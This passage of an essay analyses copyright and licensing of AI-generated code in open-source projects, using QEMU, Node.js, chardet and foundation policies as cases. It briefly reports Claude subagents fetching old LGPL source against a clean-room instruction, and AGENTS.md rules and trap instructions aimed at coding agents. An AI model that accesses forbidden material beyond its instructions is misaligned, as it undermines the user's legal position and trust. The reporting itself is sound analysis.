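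The comparison depends partly on how often models copy. In *LiCoEval* (2024), Xu, Gao and colleagues asked 14 models to write functions that already existed in open-source projects. Even among the best models, between 0.88 and 2.01 percent of the output was strikingly similar to existing code, and most models were poor at naming the right licence. This test probably produces more copying than ordinary work on QEMU's own devices would, and the models are two years old. Still, at 1 percent, 2,000 accepted functions would include about 20 close matches, though copyright might not protect all of them.

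A rate like this justifies more caution than projects show towards ordinary contributors. It does not fit well with NetBSD's presumption that all generated code is tainted, unless the presumption is only meant to make contributors ask first. QEMU's refusal is easier to defend as a choice about risk than as a conclusion about honesty. A small group of volunteers may reasonably decide that the harm from one copied driver would outweigh the benefit of a year of AI-written patches.

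### Doe v. GitHub

In the main American lawsuit about copied output from a coding model, open-source developers who had published their code on GitHub sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. The suit concerned Copilot and Codex, two coding tools that the companies had trained on public code. The developers relied heavily on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) explains that this section requires a work's "copyright management information", such as its licence, to accompany copies of the work.

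The claim closely matches the maintainers' worry about provenance. Even permissive licences require people who copy the code to keep the notice. If a tool reproduces a function without the notice, the recipient cannot tell that the function has an owner, let alone which licence applies.

Judge Jon Tigar dismissed several claims in May 2023, including fraud and parts of the section 1202 claim, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He dismissed the rest of the section 1202 claim in June 2024. *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) explains that he required the copy without the notice to be identical to the original work, and that he allowed an immediate appeal in September. The question for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was whether the statute contains that requirement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's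 *Doe 1 v. Github*. The requirement matters for code because a model may change a few variable names and keep everything else.

The court heard the case on 11 February 2026. Miller and Robertson (2026), in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies*, called the panel sceptical. According to *Nothing to Remove*, by the law firm Fenwick, the court then held that Copilot creates new code rather than copies stripped of their notices, which means Copilot had no notice to remove.

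The holding makes a section 1202 claim over a coding model's output harder to win, at least in the western states. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proof of any loss. But the defendants were the companies that made the tools, and a project like QEMU already had less to fear from such claims.

The provenance worry mostly concerns ordinary copyright infringement, which the developers had not alleged. If the 40 lines resembling a company's private retry module, from the earlier backup patch example, turned up in QEMU, the company could sue over the copied expression without showing that anyone had removed a notice. If those lines were copies, it would be no defence that Copilot generally creates new code. The appeal also did not cover the developers' separate claim that the defendants had broken the open-source licences, or the question of whether training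 on the code was lawful.

The ruling weakens the case for presuming that generated code is tainted, because the court did not treat Copilot's output as a collection of copies. It offers much less reassurance to a maintainer who accepts that most output is new but worries about the occasional copy.

### How QEMU relaxed its ban

QEMU's developers always expected to revise the rule. They wrote in their 2025 commit message that it was "best to start strict and safe, then relax". That September, Bonzini proposed an exception in *docs/code-provenance* for patches with "limited creative content", in which the creative part is deciding what to change and the edit itself is mechanical. The exception makes legal sense because, under the merger doctrine, a mechanical edit usually contains little that anyone could own or infringe. The project did not adopt it at the time.

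Bonzini's proposal of May 2026 went further and would have allowed AI for mechanical changes, documentation, tests, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Contributors would have had to contact the maintainer before submitting anything else made with AI. Bonzini argued that the tools had improved and that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble. The lack of legal trouble is fairly weak evidence, since a copyright owner may take years to notice copied code, and *Doe v. GitHub* took more than three years to reach a decision on appeal. He also acknowledged that a community of individuals lacks a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract it for a long time.

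Bonzini chose the permitted categories mainly because the project could easily remove such code if a problem appeared later. It can delete a copied test without affecting anything else, but other code may come to depend on a copied memory manager.

Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, noticed that the proposal combined two reasons that lead to different rules. If the problem is the work of reviewing, a maintainer willing to do it can make an exception, but if the aim is to limit how much code QEMU might have to remove, he argued, the limit should apply to the whole project. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code to be so specific to QEMU that the chance of accidental copying was nil. "Nil" is too strong, but a model has fewer places to copy from when the code is needed only because of QEMU's own interfaces.

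Maydell's objection can be extended to the other reason for refusing AI code:

| Reason for refusing | Does a 20-line limit help? | Could one maintainer sensibly waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may own the output | A little, because the licence fails to cover fewer lines | Not really, because the whole project bears the loss |
| The output may copy protected code | Yes, there is less to copy and less to remove | Only if the code is very specific to the project |
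| Review takes too much time | Yes | Yes, if that maintainer does the reviewing |

Bonzini gave two examples of larger changes he would accept. One was adjusting human-designed QEMU code while the matching kernel interface was still changing. The other was having a model generate repetitive Rust code from documentation the contributor had already written. In both, a person settles the design first, which would also give the contributor a better claim to authorship than a short prompt would.

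The developers disagreed more about documentation. Maydell was least enthusiastic about AI-written documentation, because code at least has to compile and pass tests. He also wanted documentation to record what people intended, which a model cannot recover from the code alone. Tsirkin valued the help AI gives non-native English speakers. Maydell did not object to using AI to correct or translate text that a person had written.

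QEMU relaxed its rule on AI-generated code in December 2026, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). Submitters take responsibility for the generated code and mark it with an "AI-used-for:" label. The project still excludes large changes because the community has no consensus on them. Only people may write to maintainers, open issues or send pull requests. They may use AI to correct the grammar of their own text and may quote the output of automated bug-finding tools.

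In the May draft, the label's values were code, tests, documentation and research, and contributors could add a short explanation such as "refactoring". They did not have to name the model. The label resembles the tag Ryabitsev had suggested for the kernel, and it gives a reviewer more useful information than a product name. It would also help the project find the generated code if somebody later claimed a model had copied their work.

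### Enforcing a ban without a reliable detector

A maintainer usually cannot tell from a finished patch whether a person or a model wrote it. QEMU's ban therefore applied when AI use was "either known or suspected" and did not require proof. In the cover letter to the proposed policy, its drafter wrote that QEMU must decline to "(knowingly)" accept AI-generated code, conceding that some would get in unnoticed.

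Maintainers cannot reliably tell whether a single patch is AI-generated. Nobody writes 120 careful bug reports by hand in a few minutes, but a contributor who submits one generated fix a week leaves no such sign. Bennée found that the low-quality reports were becoming more plausible and harder to identify, and the project had to debate how much effort to spend on them in case some were genuine. Maintainers who act on suspicion will also reject some honest work. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that projects can copy, lets maintainers close a contribution they believe is AI-generated without a detailed explanation, and includes an apology in advance for mistakes.

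QEMU's developers also tried to get coding agents to follow the rule. Many agents read a file called AGENTS.md for instructions before they work on a project. One developer suggested wording for QEMU's *AGENTS.md* that would make agents decline to write code intended for QEMU itself. Another tested this by asking Claude Code to change how the emulated floppy controller handles input and output. The agent studied the task, then refused to write the code and offered to describe the design. The developer then told it that this was only an experiment, which the suggested wording was meant to allow. A contributor could tell the agent the same thing and submit the result anyway. In May 2026 QEMU's Alex Bennée proposed a shorter version that told agents they "MUST" follow the project's AI policy.

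Other projects use the same file to expose careless submissions. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes an instruction in NetworkManager, a Linux networking program, that makes agents include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in anything they write to the project. Automated checks then search for the word. In systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux systems, an agent that edits the source must add a line to the top of the README, and the contributor must delete it by hand to confirm that they reviewed the work. Both tricks catch people who submit output without reading it, since a contributor who reads the patch will remove the evidence. Neither project was trying to ban AI altogether.

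A ban still has some effect even if nobody can reliably detect generated code. Most contributors to a volunteer project want to keep its trust, and many will follow a clear rule. The rule also lets a maintainer close an obviously generated patch without arguing about its merits. But contributors who ignore the ban have a reason to hide their use of AI, so the project ends up with unlabelled generated code. If a copyright owner later complains of copying, that code will be harder to find than code with an "AI-used-for:" line.

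A sign-off is not necessarily false because the contributor hid the use of AI. Under QEMU's old rule, a contributor might have rewritten half of a generated patch, kept the rest and not mentioned AI. If the generated half copied nobody's work, the contributor had created the patch in part and had as much right as anyone to submit it. The statement in clause (a) could then have been true, even though the contributor had broken QEMU's rule and misled its reviewers.

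## The Node.js pull request and the rules foundations have written

Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had no guidelines on AI when Matteo Collina submitted a very large contribution in January 2026. He disclosed that he had built it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Node.js contributors certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), and another developer argued that nobody could truthfully do so for code produced this way. Within weeks, the OpenJS Foundation, the project's legal home, had written an AI policy for all its projects.

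### A virtual file system and an objection

Collina co-founded the software company Platformatic and sits on the Node.js Technical Steering Committee, according to InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026). He proposed a virtual file system that lets programs use files that exist only in memory as if they were on disk. Platformatic's *why nodejs needs a virtual file system*, an early account, gave the system's size as almost 14,000 lines, and by March it had grown to about 19,000.

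Collina posted the pull request (a request to merge changes into a project) publicly as *Virtual File System for Node.js* (2026), under his GitHub name, mcollina. He wrote there that he had used "a significant amount of Claude Code tokens" and had reviewed all the changes himself. About half the changed lines were tests. Much of the rest was needed to intercept calls at more than 164 points inside existing Node.js functions, which he called "extremely laborious" to do by hand.

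Fedor Indutny, a Node.js collaborator, objected that the contribution "directly violates the terms of Developer's Certificate of Origin", in a comment that appears in a Hacker News discussion started by voctor. Collina set out the reasoning behind the objection in *The DCO Debate* (2026), published in his newsletter, Adventures in Nodeland. The model may have been trained on code with no licence or an incompatible one and may reproduce some of it, so the contributor can't be sure they have the right to submit the output. Calling the model a tool doesn't resolve this, because someone who copies GPL-licensed code with `cp -rf`, a command that copies whole directories, is also using a tool.

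The comparison with `cp -rf` shows that using a tool doesn't excuse copying, but it doesn't show that any copying happened. The command only copies, and its user knows the source. A coding model mostly writes new text, and its user usually can't tell when it has copied. An objector would have needed to find a copied passage in Collina's patch to show that his certification was false.

Indutny also made a broader argument against the AI guidelines Node.js was then drafting. He argued that generated code cannot be open source, whatever the prompt, because it carries no explicit licence and gives no credit to "the original authors". This assumes that all generated code has original authors who are owed attribution. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Copilot suggests that no such attribution is owed for most output. Some of the code may have no owner who could license it, but as with QEMU, that weakens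 the licence but not the certification.

### Collina's answer

Collina replied that the DCO has always been about whether people have the right to submit code, not how they write it. He said that if a licence turns out to be wrong, the person who signed is responsible, just as if they had copied the code by hand. He also pointed out that developers often paste in answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, without much thought about licensing.

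He is right about who is responsible for a mistake, but taking responsibility for a statement doesn't make it true, as the 40 copied lines in the backup patch showed. The Stack Overflow comparison has a similar weakness, because contributors commonly break the same promise by being careless about those licences.

Collina also relied on the Linux kernel's rule, Red Hat's analysis, and a comment from Robin Ginn, the OpenJS Foundation's executive director. Ginn wrote that she had "checked with legal" and that the foundation was "fine with the DCO on AI-assisted contributions". This matters because the foundation hosts Node.js, and contributors who certify their work to the project are entitled to know how the foundation interprets the DCO. But her comment gave no reasons, and no foundation can waive the rights of an outside company whose code appears in a patch.

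He called the three organisations independent, which slightly overstates their separation, since the OpenJS Foundation operates under the Linux Foundation. Collina disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently given him free subscriptions, as they had other maintainers, but said he had paid for the ones he used on this contribution.

### The petition and what happened to the code

A petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, went up on Change.org on 20 March 2026. Its signatories asked the steering committee to vote no on the question "Is AI-assisted development allowed?" and to refuse "LLM generated rewrites of core internals". They quoted the DCO in full, acknowledged the foundation's legal opinion, and called the certificate "only a small part of the issue". They had three other concerns:

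- AI companies train their models on copyrighted works and unattributed open-source code.
- Reliance on AI can hinder learning, so fewer people may come to understand the Node.js core, which would put the project's future at risk.
- The tools cost money, and reviewers should be able to reproduce generated code without paying for a subscription.

The demand for reproducibility would be hard to meet even if the tools were free, because the same prompt often produces different code. Nobody expects a human contributor's work to be reproducible. The worry about understanding the code is more serious, and it applies to any patch of this size, whoever wrote it. Two reviewers had already said this one would take them time.

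Discussion of AI soon crowded out the technical review, and a project member locked the thread. He explained that the foundation's lawyers had cleared the DCO question and that more argument about it there would not help (Node.js, 2026). On 6 May, Collina split off a much smaller version with the new module but none of the changes to existing functions. The merged version works only if the user starts Node.js with the flag `--experimental-vfs` (mcollina, 2026). It shipped on 24 June, and the release announcement, *Node.js 26.4.0 (Current)*, lists Collina's name beside the feature (du Hamel, 2026). The original pull request was still open in early July, and in September Node.js' *Virtual File System* still described the module as experimental.

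Indutny formally objected on legal grounds to the guidelines that RafaelGSS (2026) had proposed in *doc* in March. On 29 May, RafaelGSS dismissed the objection under a Node.js rule that lets the project do so after two weeks without a response. This removed an obstacle to merging the guidelines, but nobody had to decide whether Indutny was right. The guidelines were still unmerged in early July.

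### Did Collina build it?

"I created that VFS implementation," Collina wrote. He compared Claude Code to his grandmother's pasta machine. Nobody doubted that the pasta was hers, because she chose the flour, eggs, thickness and shape.

By Collina's own account, Claude Code implemented the file-system methods, set up the tests and generated the documentation, while he concentrated on the architecture and the design of the interface. Claude Code therefore had more to decide than a machine that only carries out its operator's settings. Collina's role was closer to that of someone who directs a project, checks all the work and sends some back for changes. He can fairly take credit for the result and is responsible for its faults, but he didn't write all of it.

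Several people contributed to one decision during the review. Operating systems give each open file a number, and the patch numbered its virtual files from 10,000 upwards to avoid a clash. A reader pointed out that Linux readily issues numbers above 10,000. Another developer guessed that Claude had seen a macOS default and "ran with it", and Collina answered that 10,000 was the limit on his own Linux machine. A developer of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, described how Yarn marks virtual files by setting a high bit in the number, and Collina adopted that approach.

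Collina could explain the original choice and took responsibility for replacing it, which is what a maintainer wants from a contributor. But the better idea came from Yarn, and copyright doesn't protect a way of numbering files, no matter who thought of it, because it is a method.

Much of the interface has the same problem. Collina deliberately gave the virtual file system the functions that programmers already know from Node.js, such as `readFileSync` and `mkdirSync`. Compatibility dictated those names and most of what the functions accept and return, so a court applying the filter from *Altai* would probably exclude them even if he had typed every character. He also used a separate hook for each file function so that ordinary file operations would not slow down when no virtual file system was in use. A court could treat that as a choice that efficiency required.

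Collina's best claim to copyright is in the larger structure. He separated the storage backends, which he called providers, from the part that users call and from the code that connects it to the rest of Node.js. Other arrangements were possible, and another Node.js member had sketched one in which the existing file module would become one instance of a virtual file system. If Collina specified an original structure and the generated code followed it, he may have some copyright in that structure. His prompts would help show whether he specified it, but the pull request records only the result.

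Under the US Copyright Office's reasoning, reading and accepting generated code does not make someone its author, so checking every line doesn't strengthen Collina's claim to authorship. He would own any original expression he added when rewriting the code. He also argued that without AI the work "simply wouldn't have happened", but a client who commissions a program can say the same of the programmer, and the court in *Payday* did not treat such a client as an author.

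Collina asked whether the reviewers were co-authors too, and answered that they "always have been". Under copyright law, they usually are not. American courts generally require each joint author to contribute protectable expression and to intend joint authorship, and a reviewer who asks for a different function call rarely does either. His answer makes sense if "author" means someone who helped to make the software good, and Collina was certainly an author in that sense. He could also certify that he had created the virtual file system "in whole or in part", in the ordinary sense of those words, although his right to submit every line still depended on Claude not having copied any.

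### What the foundations require

The OpenJS Foundation's board adopted its *Policy on Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026) on 27 March, nine days after Collina's post. The policy closely follows the kernel's document, including the ban on sign-offs by AI tools and the list of the submitter's duties. Unlike that document, it applies to everyone who submits code to a project the foundation hosts, "whether or not their project requires the sign-off". A contributor to a project without the DCO therefore accepts the same responsibility, but leaves no signed statement that a court could read later, and may never have seen the policy.

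The policy does not use the words "author" or "copyright". It refers throughout to the "submitter", which avoids the question that Collina's pasta machine raised. The Academy Software Foundation (ASWF), which hosts open-source software for film-making, does call the human who submits a pull request "the author", citing responsibility for the code. A foundation can use the word this way in its own rules, but that would not bind a court deciding who owns the code.

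Two older sets of rules focus more on where code comes from. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* covers its projects generally, and each project may add its own rules. The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts OpenStack, began drafting its policy in 2023 and revised it in September 2026.

| Foundation | Disclosing the use of AI | Other people's code in the output | The tool's terms of use |
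|---|---|---|---|
| OpenJS Foundation | Strongly recommended, with a tag that names the tool | No specific steps, but the submission must comply with the project's licence | Not covered |
| Linux Foundation | No general rule | Confirm permission, and supply attribution and licence details | Must not restrict the output in ways that conflict with the project's licence or policies |
| OpenInfra Foundation | Required when AI materially shaped the contribution | Must be under an open-source licence, in the public domain or used with permission | The tool must not claim proprietary rights in the output |

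The Linux Foundation's rule on other people's code is the most demanding as written, but it applies only if the AI output includes such code, and the contributor may not know whether it does. Like Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the OpenInfra Foundation point to tool features that check output for matches with existing code. OpenInfra expects contributors to turn these features on where they exist.

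OpenInfra wants its labels to help people trace the origin of code "if questions arise". It also tells reviewers to consider removing the label if people have substantially reworked a change during review. That seems unwise, because a patch can still contain a copied function after extensive reworking, and the label would be the easiest way to find it.

According to the OpenInfra Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation was the first to propose a "Generated-By" label, in its guidance on generative tools. OpenInfra still accepts that label but now prefers "Assisted-By", because AI tools help developers in many ways. People who sign Apache's contributor agreement promise that each contribution is their "original creation", and a "Generated-By" label gives others a reason to ask whether it was. "Assisted-By" gives them less reason to ask, although the choice of label doesn't affect who wrote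 the code.

Node.js has been drafting rules that differ slightly from those of its foundation, OpenJS. The OpenJS policy calls for a tag identifying the AI assistant. The Node.js draft recommends putting commercial brand names in the pull request instead of the commit message, so that companies cannot use commit messages for marketing. Kernel developers also complained about free advertising. The Node.js draft is firmer about contributors understanding their code. When asked why a change is an improvement, they can never answer, "I'm not sure. The AI did it."

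### What a vendor's promise of ownership is worth

AI companies commonly tell customers that they own what the tool generates, or transfer to them whatever rights the company has in it. This is only a promise between the company and its customer, though a developer could easily mistake it for proof of copyright.

A copyright can be enforced against everyone, including people who have never dealt with the AI company or its customer, and in the United States it exists only where the Copyright Act grants it. If nobody was the author of a piece of code, the company has no copyright to transfer. Similarly, a bookseller could sign a contract giving a customer all rights in *Hamlet*, but the customer still couldn't stop anyone else from publishing it.

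Suppose a developer generates a parser from one short prompt, under an AI vendor's terms that give her ownership of the output, and publishes it under a copyleft licence. A company then copies the parser into a closed-source product. The vendor's terms don't bind the company, which never agreed to them, so she has to rely on copyright to stop it. An American court would probably rule that the parser has no copyright protection.

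The promise has some value because it can stop the AI company from claiming the code later. It could matter more in Britain, where a court might conceivably decide that the company made the "arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work and was therefore its author, with a copyright to transfer. But the company cannot give away rights that belong to somebody else, so the promise offers no protection if the tool reproduced another developer's function.

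Terms of use can also restrict what customers do with the output. The OpenInfra Foundation warns that some vendors keep the copyright in generated code. Like a promise of ownership, such a clause cannot create copyright where the law recognises none. But the customer may have agreed to limits on using or sharing the code, and those limits can be enforceable as a contract. A ban on using it in competing products, for example, would conflict with an open-source licence that allows any use. A contributor might then break a contract by submitting code that nobody owns, which is why the Linux Foundation tells contributors to check the terms first.

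### How many projects have rules

The fullest count comes from *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), which found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, a measure of popularity. The sample excluded copies of other projects and repositories with fewer than 100 commits or none in 2026. Hora and Robbes searched the contribution guides for terms such as "LLM" and "AI agents", read the 158 guides that matched, and discarded 45 that had no AI policy. They also looked for separate files with names like `AI_POLICY.md`.

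Of those 118 policies, 60 welcome AI-assisted contributions, 32 permit them without encouraging them, and 26 discourage them. The often-quoted figure of 78 percent in favour is the share of these policies that welcome or permit such contributions. Only 92 of the 1,000 repositories had written permission, while 882 had no written policy, which is neither permission nor refusal. The 26 projects that discourage AI-assisted work range from Mastodon, which does "not encourage" it, to those that ban it outright.

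Hora and Robbes found that 88 policies require a human to oversee the contribution and 60 require contributors to disclose AI use. The second figure may be slightly high, because their examples of required disclosure include Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, whose maintainers only "encourage" it. The maintainers of the database ClickHouse tell contributors that they don't need to mention AI at all, since it is a normal tool like a keyboard.

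*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, covers foundations as well as projects. RedMonk found 72 formal policies among 86 or 87 major organisations (it gives both totals). The rate is far higher than in the GitHub study, but the samples are too different to compare, because RedMonk chose prominent organisations and one foundation's policy can cover dozens of projects.

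Neither source shows how many policies mention copyright or provenance. Hora and Robbes did not count this and left licensing to future work. RedMonk rated each policy's concern with copyright as high, medium or low, but "low" covers both policies that mention it briefly and those that never do, and a policy could earn a "medium" just for requiring the DCO. RedMonk acknowledges that other researchers might have rated the policies differently. Overall, it judges that most policies prioritize code quality and reviewers' time over legal risk.

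Searching the policies for the word "copyright" would miss the OpenJS policy, which makes the submitter responsible for licensing without using the word.

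## The chardet rewrite: who can license code that may have no author

Node.js kept its permissive licence when it merged Collina's virtual file system, so it made little practical difference whether anybody owned the code. But the licence was one of the main reasons for rewriting chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet in 2006 and released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a copyleft licence for libraries that lets programs under other licences use them. In early March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released version 7.0.0, which he had rewritten with Claude, under the MIT licence, a permissive one that requires little more than keeping its notice. On 4 March Pilgrim opened an issue in the project's repository titled "No right to relicense this project".

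Pilgrim argued that the new code derives from the old. If it does, the LGPL still applies and Blanchard could not change the licence alone. If it doesn't, the MIT licence has legal effect only if someone holds copyright in the new code, and there may be no such person because Claude wrote nearly all of it.

### How Blanchard made version 7

In 2015, the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, which accepts only permissively licensed code. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard as writing in 2021 that he still had no way to relicense the library. Pilgrim had ported chardet from Mozilla's C++ code, and other people had contributed since, so Blanchard would have needed permission from all of them.

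A rewrite would avoid this if it took none of their expression. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard says he typed a list of requirements on his phone, started Claude in an empty repository, told it not to use LGPL or GPL code, and had a new library in five days. He was trying to approximate a clean room, in which one team studies the original program and writes a specification, and a separate team writes a new program from it without seeing the original.

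Blanchard had maintained the old chardet code for more than a decade, and Claude had also been exposed to it, so the rewrite was not a true clean-room process. When he asked Claude to describe chardet from memory, it explained the detection method in detail, though it left out several components and invented names for some internal states.

In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard wrote that the new repository had "no access to the old source tree". He later went through the transcripts and published every exception he found. Some were at his request, such as access to a list he had compiled of which encodings belong to which era. The most serious exception happened without his asking on 27 February, when Claude's subagents (helper agents to which it assigns parts of a task) fetched all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` while checking how some old options behaved. Claude had committed the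 new detection engine two days earlier, so that file cannot have shaped it. Git attributes 510 of the lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim, but Blanchard concedes that the file contains design patterns from Mozilla.

### Does the new code derive from the old?

Pilgrim argued that the maintainers' "ample exposure" to the original made the claim of a complete rewrite irrelevant, and that adding "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. The blog post *You never actually own a project* agrees with him. He is right about the code generator, since a rewrite that keeps somebody's protected expression infringes whether a person or a model typed it. But exposure alone is not infringement. An American court would ask whether Blanchard had access to the old code, which nobody disputes, and whether the new code contains protected expression from it. A clean room is useful evidence that nobody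 copied, but even without one, Pilgrim would have to identify protected expression that Blanchard or Claude copied.

Blanchard looked for it with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names:

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |

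The average is a poor guide. Version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code unchanged, but its average similarity to 5.2.0 was only 3.30 percent because Blanchard had added a lot of material for training the detector. The highest similarity figure is more informative, and it is also very low for version 7. JPlag found three matches: import statements, command-line tool setup, and a list of language codes that it misidentified as a list of settings.

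A second tool, Copydetect, reported a 59 percent match for one file, but that file is a three-line launcher. It also found a 10 percent match between `universaldetector.py` and its replacement. The matching code includes a table of equivalent encodings and a way of counting null bytes. Blanchard answers that the table records facts and that there are few ways to count null bytes in Python. The *Altai* filter removes facts and code that can be written in only a few ways.

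These tools compare text, but one program can derive from another without sharing any text. Corbet gives the example of a model translating chardet into Lisp. A similarity checker would find almost nothing, but most people would say the translation derived from the original. So the structure matters more. The old library ran dozens of detectors in parallel, and each kept its own running confidence score. Version 7 passes the data through twelve stages in sequence, and each stage either gives an answer or narrows the list of candidates. Blanchard also found the same basic techniques in detectors that Firefox, Google and IBM developed separately, which suggests that the techniques follow largely from the problem itself.

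Blanchard has an obvious interest in this result, but he published the code and the transcripts, so Pilgrim or anyone else can check it. Git's line-by-line attribution, which credits no line of version 7 to Pilgrim, is his weakest evidence because it credits all 3,931 lines to Blanchard, who says he wrote none of them by hand.

Richard Fontana, a Red Hat employee who helped write the current version of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7 to be released under the LGPL. In a comment quoted in Willison's *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (2026), he noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material surviving from earlier versions. The open-source lawyer Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably right. On the published evidence, Pilgrim's copyright claim looks weak.

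His complaint about the name is stronger. Blanchard called version 7 an independent work but released it as the next version of chardet, so that programs would receive it automatically. Meeker treats this as a trademark question and suggests that after so many years Blanchard may effectively control the name. The name doesn't affect whether Blanchard copied any code.

### Who could put a licence on version 7?

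Fontana questioned a different step, the choice of licence. In a thread that Beasley (2026) started on the legal mailing list of Fedora, a Linux distribution, Fontana wrote on 19 March that the MIT licence might be wrong for code that was "more or less entirely AI-generated", assuming that nobody can own such code.

Blanchard's requirements would do little to make him the author under American law. He asked for compatibility with the old interface, high accuracy, speed and no dependencies, all of which describe what the library should do. His request for a "clean, modern design" resembles the instructions that failed in Munich. The design document is a better basis for a claim, because it set out the architecture before Claude wrote the code. However, Blanchard produced it with a brainstorming tool that runs in Claude, so somebody would have to read the transcripts to find out who proposed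 the twelve stages. He has published them in full, and few developers could produce as good a record.

Blanchard's claim to authorship is also in tension with his defence against the charge of copying. He says he did not copy the old library because the implementation choices came from Claude and not from his "muscle memory". But to license the code as its author, he would need to show that at least some of those choices were his. He told Pilgrim that he had been "deeply involved in designing, reviewing, and iterating on every aspect of it", which supports his claim to authorship and slightly weakens his defence. Both positions can be true if he chose a new architecture and left the code to Claude, but then his copyright covers at most the architecture.

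Blanchard avoided having to prove any of this. On 24 March, according to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), the project replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD for every release in the 7.x series. 0BSD lets people do anything with the code without keeping a notice. He says the change "sidesteps the question" of whether copyright covers AI-generated code.

### A licence on code that nobody owns

If nobody holds copyright in the code, ignoring the licence's conditions infringes nothing. How much this matters depends on what the conditions were:

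| Who holds copyright in version 7? | Effect of the MIT licence | Effect of 0BSD | Effect of the LGPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Users can drop the notice | None, since 0BSD has no conditions to lose | Users can ignore the copyleft terms |
| Blanchard | Users must keep the notice | Users have his permission and owe nothing | Anyone who distributes a modified library must share it under the LGPL |
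| Pilgrim or another earlier contributor, for part of it | Blanchard can't give permission for that part | Blanchard can't give permission for that part | Users already have the earlier contributors' permission |

The 0BSD column shows why the switch was sensible. If nobody owns the code, the licence does no harm. If Blanchard owns some of it, perhaps because a British court thinks he made the necessary arrangements, users have his permission to use it. But 0BSD does not help if the code contains Pilgrim's expression, so Meeker calls the choice between MIT and 0BSD a red herring as far as Pilgrim's objection is concerned.

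One reader of Corbet's article wrote that "where you really want copyright is licenses like the GPL". Another replied that anyone could turn the unowned version back into an LGPL library by adding LGPL code to it. That would only partly work, because the LGPL would cover the additions but everyone else could still use the version without them.

People will keep adding to version 7, and some of their additions will have a human author. chardet's *Changelog* now marks entries "via Claude" if Blanchard or another contributor developed them with Claude Code, and he states that his own unmarked entries involved no AI. Fontana suggested on the Fedora list that projects like this should have an easy way to say which licence they want for later human contributions. Under 0BSD, it hardly matters which parts of chardet have a human author. A copyleft project that starts with a generated codebase would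 need to know, because its licence would take effect only as people wrote parts of the program themselves.

A licence notice normally comes with a copyright notice, and on a wholly generated file that notice may be false. Claiming a copyright one doesn't have is called copyfraud, and FSFE discusses it together with hiding the use of AI, which often accompanies it. A developer who generates a whole file, writes "Copyright 2026" at the top and doesn't mention the tool leads other people to think they need permission. Under section 506(c) of the US Copyright Act, a false notice is a crime only if the person knows it is false and intends to defraud, and the fine is at most $2,500. A developer who honestly believes that fifty rounds of corrections made them the author has not committed this offence.

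A false notice can still cost other people money. A small company might pay for a commercial licence, or write its own version, when it could have used the code freely. Projects can avoid this without leaving British users unlicensed by saying which files came from a tool and licensing whatever copyright the contributors hold in them. That notice would be accurate even if the contributors hold no copyright.

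Some projects that distribute chardet did not adopt the rewrite even after its licence changed. In April, a reviewer replying to Wang (2026), in *python3-chardet*, wrote that neither Fedora nor Debian had adopted it yet. A July patch by Anavi (2026), in *python3-chardet*, would have moved Yocto, a project for building custom Linux systems, to version 7.4.3, but Yocto has marked it as rejected. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, posting as bkuhn, said that he was leading a long analysis of the case and that commercial users should call their lawyers in the meantime. Blanchard released version 7.6.0 in August.

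### Copyleft in a file that people and AI wrote together

Most copyleft projects will face a milder version of the problem, in which people wrote part of a file and a tool generated the rest, as with the 200-line backup patch. Suppose the project uses version 2 of the GPL, and a company wants to use the code in a closed-source product.

If the company copies the whole patch, it copies the developer's 80 lines and needs her permission. The GPL gives that permission on the condition that the company licenses any work containing her code "as a whole" under the GPL. This condition also covers the 120 generated lines. She has no copyright in them, but she can make licensing them under the GPL a condition of using her own lines. The condition applies only if the copier takes some of the code she wrote.

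If the company copies only the 120 generated lines, it needs nobody's permission in the United States, and the GPL has no effect. The company could also copy everything, ask a coding agent to replace her 80 lines, and distribute only the result, which would put it in much the same position as Blanchard. If the result kept none of her expression, including any protected structure, she could not object to it, although the company's temporary copies might give her a separate claim.

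The amount of human code therefore matters in practice. An agent can replace 80 lines in a few minutes. Replacing the human-written parts of a large program and testing the result takes longer, but Blanchard did something like it in five days.

In an American lawsuit the developer would have to prove two things, which the Supreme Court set out in *Feist*: that she owns a valid copyright, and that the company copied original elements of her work. The dispute would probably go like this:

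1. She registers the patch and disclaims the generated code. If she does so within five years of publication, the court presumes that her copyright is valid.
2. She shows that the company had access to the patch and that its product contains similar code.
3. The company argues that the similar parts have no human author. It can point to her disclaimer, to an "AI-used-for:" label or to the size and timing of her commits.
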